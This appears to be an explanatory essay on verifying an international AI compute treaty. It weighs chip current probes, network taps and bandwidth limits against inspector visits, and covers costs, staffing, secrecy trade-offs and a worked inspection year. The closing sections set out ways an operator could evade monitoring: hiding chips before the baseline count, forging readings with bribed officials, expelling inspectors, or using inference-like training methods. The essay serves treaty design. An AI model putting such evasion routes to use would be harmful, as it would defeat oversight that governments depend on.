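If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose from being caught, the detection probability must stay above 50 percent to deter cheating. An inspectorate could then lower a target from 90 to 60 percent, but not to the 20 percent that the IAEA's criteria count as low.

### Would two rivals accept different treatment?

The United States and China would probably insist on equal treatment but might disagree on what that means. Suppose one declares 300 similar sites and the other 100, and each accepts 100 visits a year to different, randomly chosen sites. Inspectors would visit every site in the second country but only a third of those in the first. Equal coverage would require three times as many visits to the first country, whose government might call that discrimination.

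Neither country has been subject to the IAEA's full system. Both are among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, whose voluntary agreements let the IAEA inspect only facilities it selects from a list the state offers. Russia's complaint that monitoring at Votkinsk had become one-sided suggests that a major power may resent unequal inspections even when there is a technical reason for them.

The two rivals could instead write one formula into the treaty that sets the number of visits and record checks based on a site's chips and network links. The numbers would differ between the countries, but no official would have discretion over them. The countries could also agree on a single list of events that trigger more inspections. The formula would be better without judgments about a government's general cooperation, since each side would suspect the other of influencing them.

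State-level plans would be more suitable for the treaty's other members than for the two rivals, but they would save less money than the IAEA's plans do. This is because states in good standing with the IAEA hold most of the world's safeguarded nuclear material, whereas the two rivals probably hold most of the AI chips.

### When the paths change within months

A path analysis for chips would go out of date quickly. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a violator could train an equally capable model in 29 days with 21 pooled clusters instead of 63. Inspectors who looked only for groups of at least 50 clusters would be using an adequate threshold in January but would miss the violation by December. Better methods of distributed training could suddenly have the same effect.

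The Additional Protocol shows the risk of relying on governments to keep a technical list current. It requires states to report exports of equipment on a mid-1990s list that came from a group of nuclear exporters. By 2016, the exporters were on the thirteenth version of their own list. The IAEA's board can update the protocol's list for all members on the advice of an expert working group, and changes take effect after four months. But Rockwood and colleagues found that in more than two decades the board had never convened the group.

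A compute inspectorate could review its path analysis every three months, and immediately after a major technical advance. Any reduction in monitoring could expire after each review unless the inspectorate renewed it. If governments disagreed about the new risks, the stricter schedule would return automatically. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, disagreement leaves the old list in force.

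## What do the two approaches cost, and what do they reveal?

Stricter inspection schedules need more inspectors, and the treaty's members would have to pay for them. The IAEA is the best guide to the cost, since it funds cameras, remote links and visits from one budget.

### What the IAEA pays

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39 percent of the agency's operating budget. Voluntary contributions add to this amount. Unit costs are better calculated from 2023 figures, because the IAEA published funding and activity together for that year. It had €190 million for verification, including €28 million from outside the regular budget, and its staff spent 14,302 days in the field. It covered 1,367 facilities and other locations, so the cost was about €139,000 per location, or €13,300 per field day.

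The IAEA's workload has changed little since 2023. Its *Annual Report 2024* gives 14,777 field days, and Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, compared with 3,136 in 2023.

One more day in the field would cost much less than €13,300, because that average also includes laboratories, satellite images, software and analysis at headquarters. According to the IAEA, only about 275 of the roughly 870 safeguards staff are inspectors who regularly visit sites. They therefore average about 52 days a year in the field.

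Equipment is the main fixed cost. By mid-2025 the safeguards department owned about 55,600 items that had cost more than €259 million, according to the IAEA. If the average item lasted ten years, replacing them would take €26 million a year, about a seventh of the 2023 total. The agency expects that from the late 2020s replacement will need more money than governments have historically contributed, yet its members have frozen the regular budget without allowing for inflation. When money is tight, an inspectorate that depends on visits can make fewer of them, but one that depends on instruments can delay replacing them only until they start to fail.

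### Visitors, residents and probes at one site

There is no compute inspectorate whose accounts we could consult, so the figures for a data center have to rest on assumptions. The structure of the cost is clearer:

yearly cost = fixed cost + number of visits × cost per visit

The cost of continuous monitoring is mostly fixed. The inspectorate has to buy and install instruments, secure the data link and pay people to review the data, no matter how often inspectors visit. Periodic inspection involves mostly salaries and travel costs.

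Resident inspectors are expensive because staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A person who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 hours, so each post needs five people, or ten if two rival states each insist on having someone there. A team of four that visits for five days each quarter works 80 inspector-days a year on site. At the IAEA's rate of 52 field days per inspector, that takes about one and a half inspectors.

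The table applies these numbers to the reference site. It assumes an inspector costs €250,000 a year, including overheads, and each trip costs €3,000 per person. It also assumes that a current probe costs €100 per chip to buy and install and lasts five years, and that maintenance, transmission and review cost another €1 million a year.

| Method | Inspector-days on site per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
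| Quarterly visits by four inspectors | 80 | €0.4 million |
| Monthly visits by the same team | 240 | €1.3 million |
| One resident post | 1,095 | €1.3 million |
| Two resident posts | 2,190 | €2.5 million |
| A current probe on every chip | Few, mainly for checks and repairs | €3 million |
| A monthly count of every chip | 1,200 | €6.1 million |

Visits are the cheapest method only while they are rare. At about one a month, they cost as much as a resident post that provides more than four times as many days on site. This comparison somewhat favors resident teams, because IAEA inspectors also do desk work between trips, and someone would have to do that work for resident teams too. The estimated price of the probes could easily be several times too high or too low. But none of these sums is large compared with the cost of the site, where the chips alone would cost $3.1 billion at the 2025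 price of about $31,000 each.

In their database of treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors who work for an international institution use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. This is some evidence that instruments are more worthwhile for permanent organizations, which can spread the cost of developing a camera or a secure link over hundreds of sites. However, the pattern could have other causes, such as the different weapons the treaties cover.

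### Who would take the job?

Even with money for salaries, an inspectorate may not attract suitable applicants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior machine-learning engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer private employers competing for them. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, which has led to a loss of expertise, according to the essay.

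The pay gap matters most for tasks that require AI expertise. Inspectors can be trained to count chips, check seals and watch repairs without having worked in AI, but judging whether a training log is plausible probably takes a career in the field. If an inspectorate hired 50 such specialists at $500,000 each, it would spend $25 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the IAEA spent on all safeguards in 2023. It could afford that, but it might still lose its best people to companies that offered several times as much.

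Continuous monitoring makes better use of scarce specialists if they work at headquarters, where one person can review records from many sites. A specialist stationed at a single data center would have nothing to interpret for much of the year.

Finding enough inspectors could be a problem even for the less specialized jobs. Staffing one resident post at each of 100 sites would take 500 inspectors, nearly twice as many as the IAEA has, whereas quarterly visits to the same sites would take about 150. The IAEA trains new inspectors for six months, and its two most recent courses had 11 people each, so training 500 would take about 45 courses of that size.

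### What the operator pays

An inspectorate's budget may be the smaller part of the total cost. If an hour of one chip's time is worth €2, the reference site produces €4.8 million of computing a day. Stopping it for one day would then cost more than a year of probes or resident inspectors.

An inspection does not have to shut down the whole data center. If inspectors sampled 300 chips and each test idled an eight-chip server for four hours, the operator would lose at most 9,600 chip-hours, or about €19,000. Shutting down the whole site for a five-day visit would cost the operator €24 million. Negotiators should therefore care a good deal about whether inspectors can work while the rest of the site keeps running.

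Instruments can also be costly if they slow the chips. Losing 1 percent of the site's output would cost €17.5 million a year. The record-keeping system that Liu and Sharma built lengthened training by up to 19 percent, which would cost up to about €280 million a year if the site did only training. A current probe sits outside the chip and doesn't slow it, so it may be cheaper overall even if it is expensive to install.

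Repairs are where residents could earn their keep. If a failed chip idles its whole server until an inspector can watch the repair, the operator's yearly loss depends on how long technicians have to wait:

| When an inspector can attend | Share of the site out of use | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| At a monthly visit | 1.7% | €29 million |
| At a weekly visit | 0.4% | €7 million |
| Once a day | 0.05% | €1 million |

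A resident post would cost €1.3 million but save the operator far more than that compared with monthly visits. If technicians could make repairs under seals and cameras after a declaration in advance, the operator would save most of that money without residents. If the treaty required a witness for repairs, an inspectorate that considered only its own budget might choose monthly visits, and the operator would lose much more than the inspectorate saved.

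Escorts cost little by comparison. Two employees could accompany a visiting team for its 20 days a year, but escorting one resident at all hours would take another five people.

### Three inspections or seven?

Operators and governments may object more to what inspectors learn than to the cost. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each inspection would have given the visiting side some assurance and also a chance to spy.

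Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Suppose one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 percent chance with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could settle which chance was good enough. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

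*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this kind of dilemma is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to make a state's weapons transparent enough to show that it is complying, but not so transparent that its security suffers. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even when both would be better off without an arms race.

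Inspectors who tour the reference site's substations can check whether its power supply matches its declared chips, but they also learn which substation to bomb. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which describes a seminar by Vaynman, makes the more general point that information from monitoring can reveal other capabilities or targets.

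How much access a state will tolerate can change with its politics, so today's refusals may not be permanent. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then decide that intensive verification is worth the risk.

### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

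Daley applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare large training runs in advance, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare narrow records of chip use with chip inventories. The agreement would provide warning but not cap what either side could build.

In Daley's view, the familiar problems of verification make one another worse when the subject is AI. Getting more assurance exposes more valuable information. Limiting that exposure leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more assurance. Better AI analysis doesn't solve this, because software that is better at spotting violations is also better at inferring secrets from the same records.

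The experiments on electric current partly support this. Software that can recognize hidden training from a chip's current could also show a rival what an honest operator's chips are doing. But not every kind of record has to become more revealing as software improves. A hash of network traffic shouldn't, provided that nobody can guess the underlying data and test the guess. Its timing still shows when the traffic occurred.

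Daley also concedes that the scheme assumes rival states share an interest in warning each other. A state that expects even a short lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, however the monitoring is designed.

### A narrow stream or an open door

Continuous instruments and occasional visits leak different things.

| Method | What a rival could learn from an honest operator |
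|---|---|
| Power or current readings | When large runs start and stop, and perhaps what kind of work the chips are doing |
| Hashes of network traffic | When traffic flows, and roughly how much |
| Cameras | The layout, the staff, new equipment and how often things break |
| Resident inspectors | All that the cameras show, plus routines, friendships and overheard conversations |
| A visit to count chips | Chip types and numbers, wiring and cooling |
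| A visit with access to code | Algorithms, training data and possibly the model itself |

Even a small amount of data can be valuable. A year of hourly power readings at two bytes each takes up about 18 kilobytes, but a rival could use them to work out the date and approximate size of every run that used most of the site.

Even a list of a data center's hardware is sensitive. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that developers report all of this hardware, including chips, memory, networking and cooling, to a central authority that would keep the reports confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no such authority exists.

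### Managed access

Managed access lets a state protect its secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the permitted methods include removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. The host can also ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of searching them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

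These methods would work well for a chip count. The operator could cover the cooling system, turn off the screens and let inspectors pick their sample of 300 chips, which is only 0.3 percent of the reference site's total.

Managed access would work much less well for finding out what the chips had computed. Inspectors at a chemical plant can often do without the computers because they can sample the tanks, but logging off the computers at a data center would hide the evidence. The operator would have to offer a substitute, such as rerunning the disputed job on isolated machines while the inspectors watched.

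### Ways to reveal less

Keeping the data on site, as in Cankaya's low-trust design, is one way to limit leaks. It also protects against theft from the inspectorate, whose headquarters would be a major target for hackers if it collected detailed records from every large data center. The IAEA, which reports a rise in attempted intrusions, already keeps its most sensitive information on systems isolated from the internet. The drawback of keeping data on site is that the state can destroy it.

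The parties can also agree that equipment will report only a result, such as "matches the declaration" or "does not match." A hundred such results reveal almost nothing about a model, but they are less useful in a dispute, because a government that receives only "does not match" can't show anyone else why. The operator would then face pressure to disclose more, as Daley predicts.

Jointly built equipment addresses the operator's worry that a foreign device contains a hidden transmitter and the inspectorate's worry that the operator's device will report false data. The IAEA already shares 411 cameras that belong to state or regional authorities. Rivals would want stronger guarantees, and could build a batch of identical devices and let each side dismantle a random sample before installing the rest. This gets expensive if only a few devices have been altered. To have a 95 percent chance of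 finding at least one of five altered devices in a batch of 100, a party would have to dismantle about 45.

### Which secrets matter most?

A company that mainly wants to protect its algorithms should prefer continuous monitoring to inspections, as long as the instruments report only power readings or hashes. Foreign engineers then need to read its code only if an alarm goes unexplained. Inspections would protect the code equally well if inspectors only counted chips, but would threaten it much more if they had to determine what the chips had computed.

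Officials at a military site might prefer periodic inspections, because hour-by-hour readings could reveal a surge in computing before an operation, while a few inspections a year would reveal nothing about the weeks between them. With a day's notice, officials could also hide sensitive work before inspectors arrived, but they could hide a banned run the same way. Unannounced visits could prevent this, but they would expose more of the lawful work.

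The treaty could delay the release of a military site's readings by a month so that they don't reveal current operations. Any warning based on those readings would also arrive a month late, unless software inside the site checked them immediately and released only the warning.

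## How would a combined system work?

Most published designs use both monitoring instruments and inspection visits. They differ mainly in which method runs continuously and which follows up. A company that wants to keep its algorithms secret would want a different mix of the two than an army that wants to keep its timetable secret.

### Designs that begin with people or with instruments

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology, most of which isn't ready. Inspectors who may enter a building can count chips and put up cameras now, whereas chips that securely report their own location still need development. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them. As these mechanisms improved, operators could put more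 of their chips to permitted uses with fewer inspections.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies even more on people. In its "Whole-Lab Inspection," American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and could read internal messages and work logs. They might learn what a company intends to do, which power meters can't detect. They would also see nearly everything a rival might want to steal, so a government would let them in only if it wanted the slowdown very badly.

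Other designs rely mainly on instruments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that serious effort could make rules on AI in data centers verifiable within a few years, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One of its schemes requires narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centers.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a system with three layers. The first is a global network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that operators volunteer. In the second, inspectors would follow up anomalies and requests from member states, and routinely visit the most important sites. The third is challenge inspections, which would be available as an automatic right. The network could start quickly because much of its data comes from outside the data halls,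 but this would also make it hard to distinguish training from inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Once fully built, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, while a violator could probably get around the technical ones until research advances.

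The six layers may be less independent than they look. Taps and sensors both need someone to guard their cables, and interviews and whistleblower programs both fail if employees are too loyal or frightened to talk.

| Design | What runs constantly | What brings inspectors in | How one method checks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, low-tech version | Cameras | An initial count of the chips | The cameras show whether the counted chips stay |
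| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Inspectors at first, chip mechanisms later | Ongoing access; challenge inspections elsewhere | Inspectors cover for mechanisms that aren't ready |
| AI Frontiers | Inspectors inside the companies | They are already there | Work logs can be compared with what inspectors see |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A global data network | Anomalies, requests and routine | Visits explain what the network flags |
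| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Chip features, taps and sensors | A mismatch would be a natural trigger | Sensors test whether declared work adds up to the site's total |
| Cankaya | Network taps and physical monitoring | Records that fail a check | Guards and inspections protect the taps |

### Why each method needs the other

Suppose an operator has moved the probes of 1,000 chips to other equipment that draws a normal-looking current. Headquarters receives 100,000 normal, correctly signed signals and has no reason to suspect tampering. Visiting inspectors can run known work on 300 randomly chosen chips and check whether the probes assigned to those chips respond. They have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000.

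Inspectors without instruments don't know which chips to examine. If they arrive while 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are training a banned model, and have time to examine the work of 30 chips, they have only a 26 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. An alarm would direct them to the right racks and show the hour when the unfamiliar work began, so they would know which records to request.

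If inspectors rely only on instrument readings to decide where to go, an operator who controls the readings could keep them away from the racks they most need to see. Inspectors should therefore spend part of every visit at places they choose at random, whatever the instruments show.

### A year at the reference site

Suppose the reference site has been off during a pause, and the treaty now lets it restart for inference only. The operator has split it into 100 groups of 1,000 chips. The links between groups are too slow for training, so a training run would have to fit within one group, where 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days. The events and time limits below are invented, but the calculations use the same assumptions as before.

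Inspectors establish a baseline in January and February. No rack may start until they have counted its chips, checked its probes and sealed it. If a technician needs ten minutes to attach a probe, 50 technicians need a little over eight weeks to attach them all. In that time, inspectors spend about 100 working days in total on the count. They also trace and seal the cables between groups and witness recordings of permitted work on several days. By March they know which chips the site has, how the operator has connected them and what normal work looks like, but not what the chips did before the pause.

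**March to December: random visits.** Each day, a secret draw gives a team of four a 1 in 30 chance of being sent. This year the draws lead to nine five-day visits. The longest gap is 70 days, which isn't unusual, since about one gap in ten is at least that long. On each visit, the team examines 300 random chips with their probes and seals and finds no dummies, which suggests that dummies make up less than 1 percent of the chips. During the long gap, the chip count depends on the seals and on the probes, whose signals would change if anyone unplugged a chip.

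In April, a chip fails, one of about 96 to fail that week. The rule lets a technician replace it without an inspector present, provided the technician first files a declaration and works in view of a camera. The repair takes half an hour. Headquarters then makes the new chip alternate between busy and idle in a random pattern, and checks within minutes that its probe shows the same pattern. At that point the inspectorate has a declared serial number and a working signal. Nineteen days later, a visiting team examines the old chip in its sealed bin and confirms the entry in the register.

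In July, the probes in three groups of chips lose power for four hours. Each probe reports every minute, so headquarters notices almost at once. Under the rule for a gap this small, the chips can keep running, but any unexplained computing is added to a yearly total. If that total reaches 10^23 FLOP, headquarters sends an extra inspection team. The 3,000 chips in these groups could have performed up to 1.7×10^22 FLOP during the gap. The network taps have their own power supply, and by the next day their records account for 90 percent of the missing chip-hours. The seals are intact, so the chip count is still valid. The remaining computing, up to about 1.7×10^21 FLOP, stays unexplained and is added to the yearly total.

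**An unexplained alarm in October.** At 2:10 one morning, 400 chips in one group begin unfamiliar work. A ten-minute automatic recheck finds no fault in the sensors. At 8:00 the operator explains that a customer is running a physics simulation, and at 11:10 it stops the job at the inspectorate's request. An inspection team arrives the next day and stays for three days. The customer's invoice matches the hours, but the operator has deleted input files whose hashes the taps hold.

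The alarm can't show whether the job was training, because a monitor like Kimpson's reacts to a simulation much as it does to training. The operator didn't keep the files the treaty requires, so the inspectors report that breach and leave open whether the job was training. They know that the chips and wiring are as declared. If the job began when the alarm did, it used at most 5.2×10^21 FLOP, about half the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

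In late December, inspectors recount every chip, which takes another 100 working days and sets a new baseline. The two incidents have left about 7×10^21 FLOP unexplained, less than 1 percent of the draft's ceiling. That figure covers only the gaps the inspectorate noticed, so it would not include computation disguised well enough to fool the probes. At the prices assumed earlier, the probes, visits and two counts cost about €5 million, roughly the value of one day of the site's output.

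### From switched-off chips to monitored training

A treaty could start before the technology for a combined system was ready. During a shutdown, inspectors could seal the halls, read the power meters and return at random times to check the seals and meters. This needs no new instruments, but an idle reference site would lose about €1.75 billion of computing a year. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty would be less costly and more likely if the verification tools were closer to ready.

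Monitored inference could come next. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Sending text takes little bandwidth, so a group that produced 100,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text), at about four bytes each, would send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. Training across groups requires exchanging updates to the model. One full update to a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second. A group training alone would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have much longer to find it.

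Compressed or infrequent updates would weaken the bandwidth limit, and services that generate video need more bandwidth than those that generate text. Still, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. This method also reveals less than a network tap because it uses data about the traffic, such as its volume, but not the contents.

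Taps could then check what the groups run. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of taps between a data center and the outside world at less than 0.01 percent of the data center's upfront cost. For the reference site's $3.1 billion of chips, that is under $310,000. Taps on the much faster links inside a data center would probably need to be phased in.

Monitored training should come last because it needs those fast links. Once the operator reconnects the reference site for an approved run, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP takes seven hours instead of months. The inspectorate would then need quick alarms, taps inside the cluster and a way to check training records, all at once. An operator could reconnect one group at a time and disconnect it if the checks failed. The taps from the inference stage would remain useful because Cankaya separates capturing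 evidence from evaluating it, so a treaty could change what the isolated computers check without changing what the taps record.

Engineers are now building parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with reruns of recorded work on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Results from such tests would be a better reason to move to the next stage than a date in the treaty.

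### Should inference come first?

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much to focus on verifying inference. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends verifying inference first and training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference, though Lui doesn't oppose work on it. Lui notes that verifying training is harder but would let some training continue.

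There are good technical reasons to start with inference. If the treaty forbids all training at a site, inspectors don't have to judge whether a run is within its limit or has approval. They can also keep the chips in small groups, which a large training run can't use efficiently.

The political case for an inference-only system is weaker, because such a system supports a complete pause on training and governments may accept only a cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits approved runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, so its inspectors would need a way to verify training from the beginning. If no method existed yet, they would have to rely on close in-person supervision.

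Permitted inference can also help a forbidden project. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, so a monitored site could produce the attempts while a smaller hidden cluster trained the model on them. The updated model would have to return to the monitored site to make the next attempts, so inspectors could interrupt the cycle by allowing the site to run only approved models.

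*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI at the inference stage and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. It therefore seems sensible to introduce inference monitoring first but develop both kinds of verification at the same time. Amodo likewise favors several designs for different rules over a single plan.

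In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes a different first step, in which AI companies would regularly report how they divide their computing among research, safety and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips depends on these audited reports, because a violator could otherwise do the forbidden work on computing that nobody effectively monitors.

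*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme that combines a constant record with periodic checks. Companies would log every job and might publish a summary every two weeks. The summary would describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company says don't advance its AI's abilities. Each project's chance of being chosen would be proportional to the computing it used. If 10 percent of the computing in this category were mislabeled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project.

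Dean and Larsen consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to show that a company has cut its AI research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing, as in their example. It is not accurate enough to enforce a low ceiling, since 6 percent of the reference site's yearly output is 7.6×10^25 FLOP, or 76 runs of the largest size the draft allows.

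### What would defeat both methods

Instruments and visits can't correct each other if they start from the same false baseline. Suppose the operator hid 2,000 chips before the January count. The probes and every later recount would agree on the remaining 98,000, while the hidden chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Only outside evidence, such as a chip maker's sales records, could expose the error. A bribed official or a hacker at the inspectorate's headquarters could do similar damage by leaking visit dates and helping to forge readings.

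A state that expels the inspectorate can end continuous monitoring and periodic inspection on the same day. Other governments would then depend on sources the state doesn't control, such as their own satellites and intercepted messages. In their database of arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with such sources and seven that forbid hiding from them, all in treaties between two states. The researchers suggest that a treaty with many members should protect these sources too.

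Hardware could make expelling inspectors less useful to a violator. Scher and Thiergart describe putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor can control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If the fast links between chips needed a new permission every week, they would stop working soon after the inspectors left.

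But a rival with influence over the permissions could shut down lawful work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve its use. One party could refuse to renew a weekly permission, so negotiators would also have to decide who could block a renewal.

A new training method could evade both continuous monitoring and periodic inspection, even if no one falsified the baseline or expelled inspectors. If the method needed little communication and drew current much as inference does, the bandwidth limits would not prevent it, the probes would not detect it, and visiting inspectors might not recognize the code. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI changes on cycles of six to 24 months. The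 inspectorate would have to keep testing its instruments and inspectors against the newest methods, including ones companies would prefer to keep secret.
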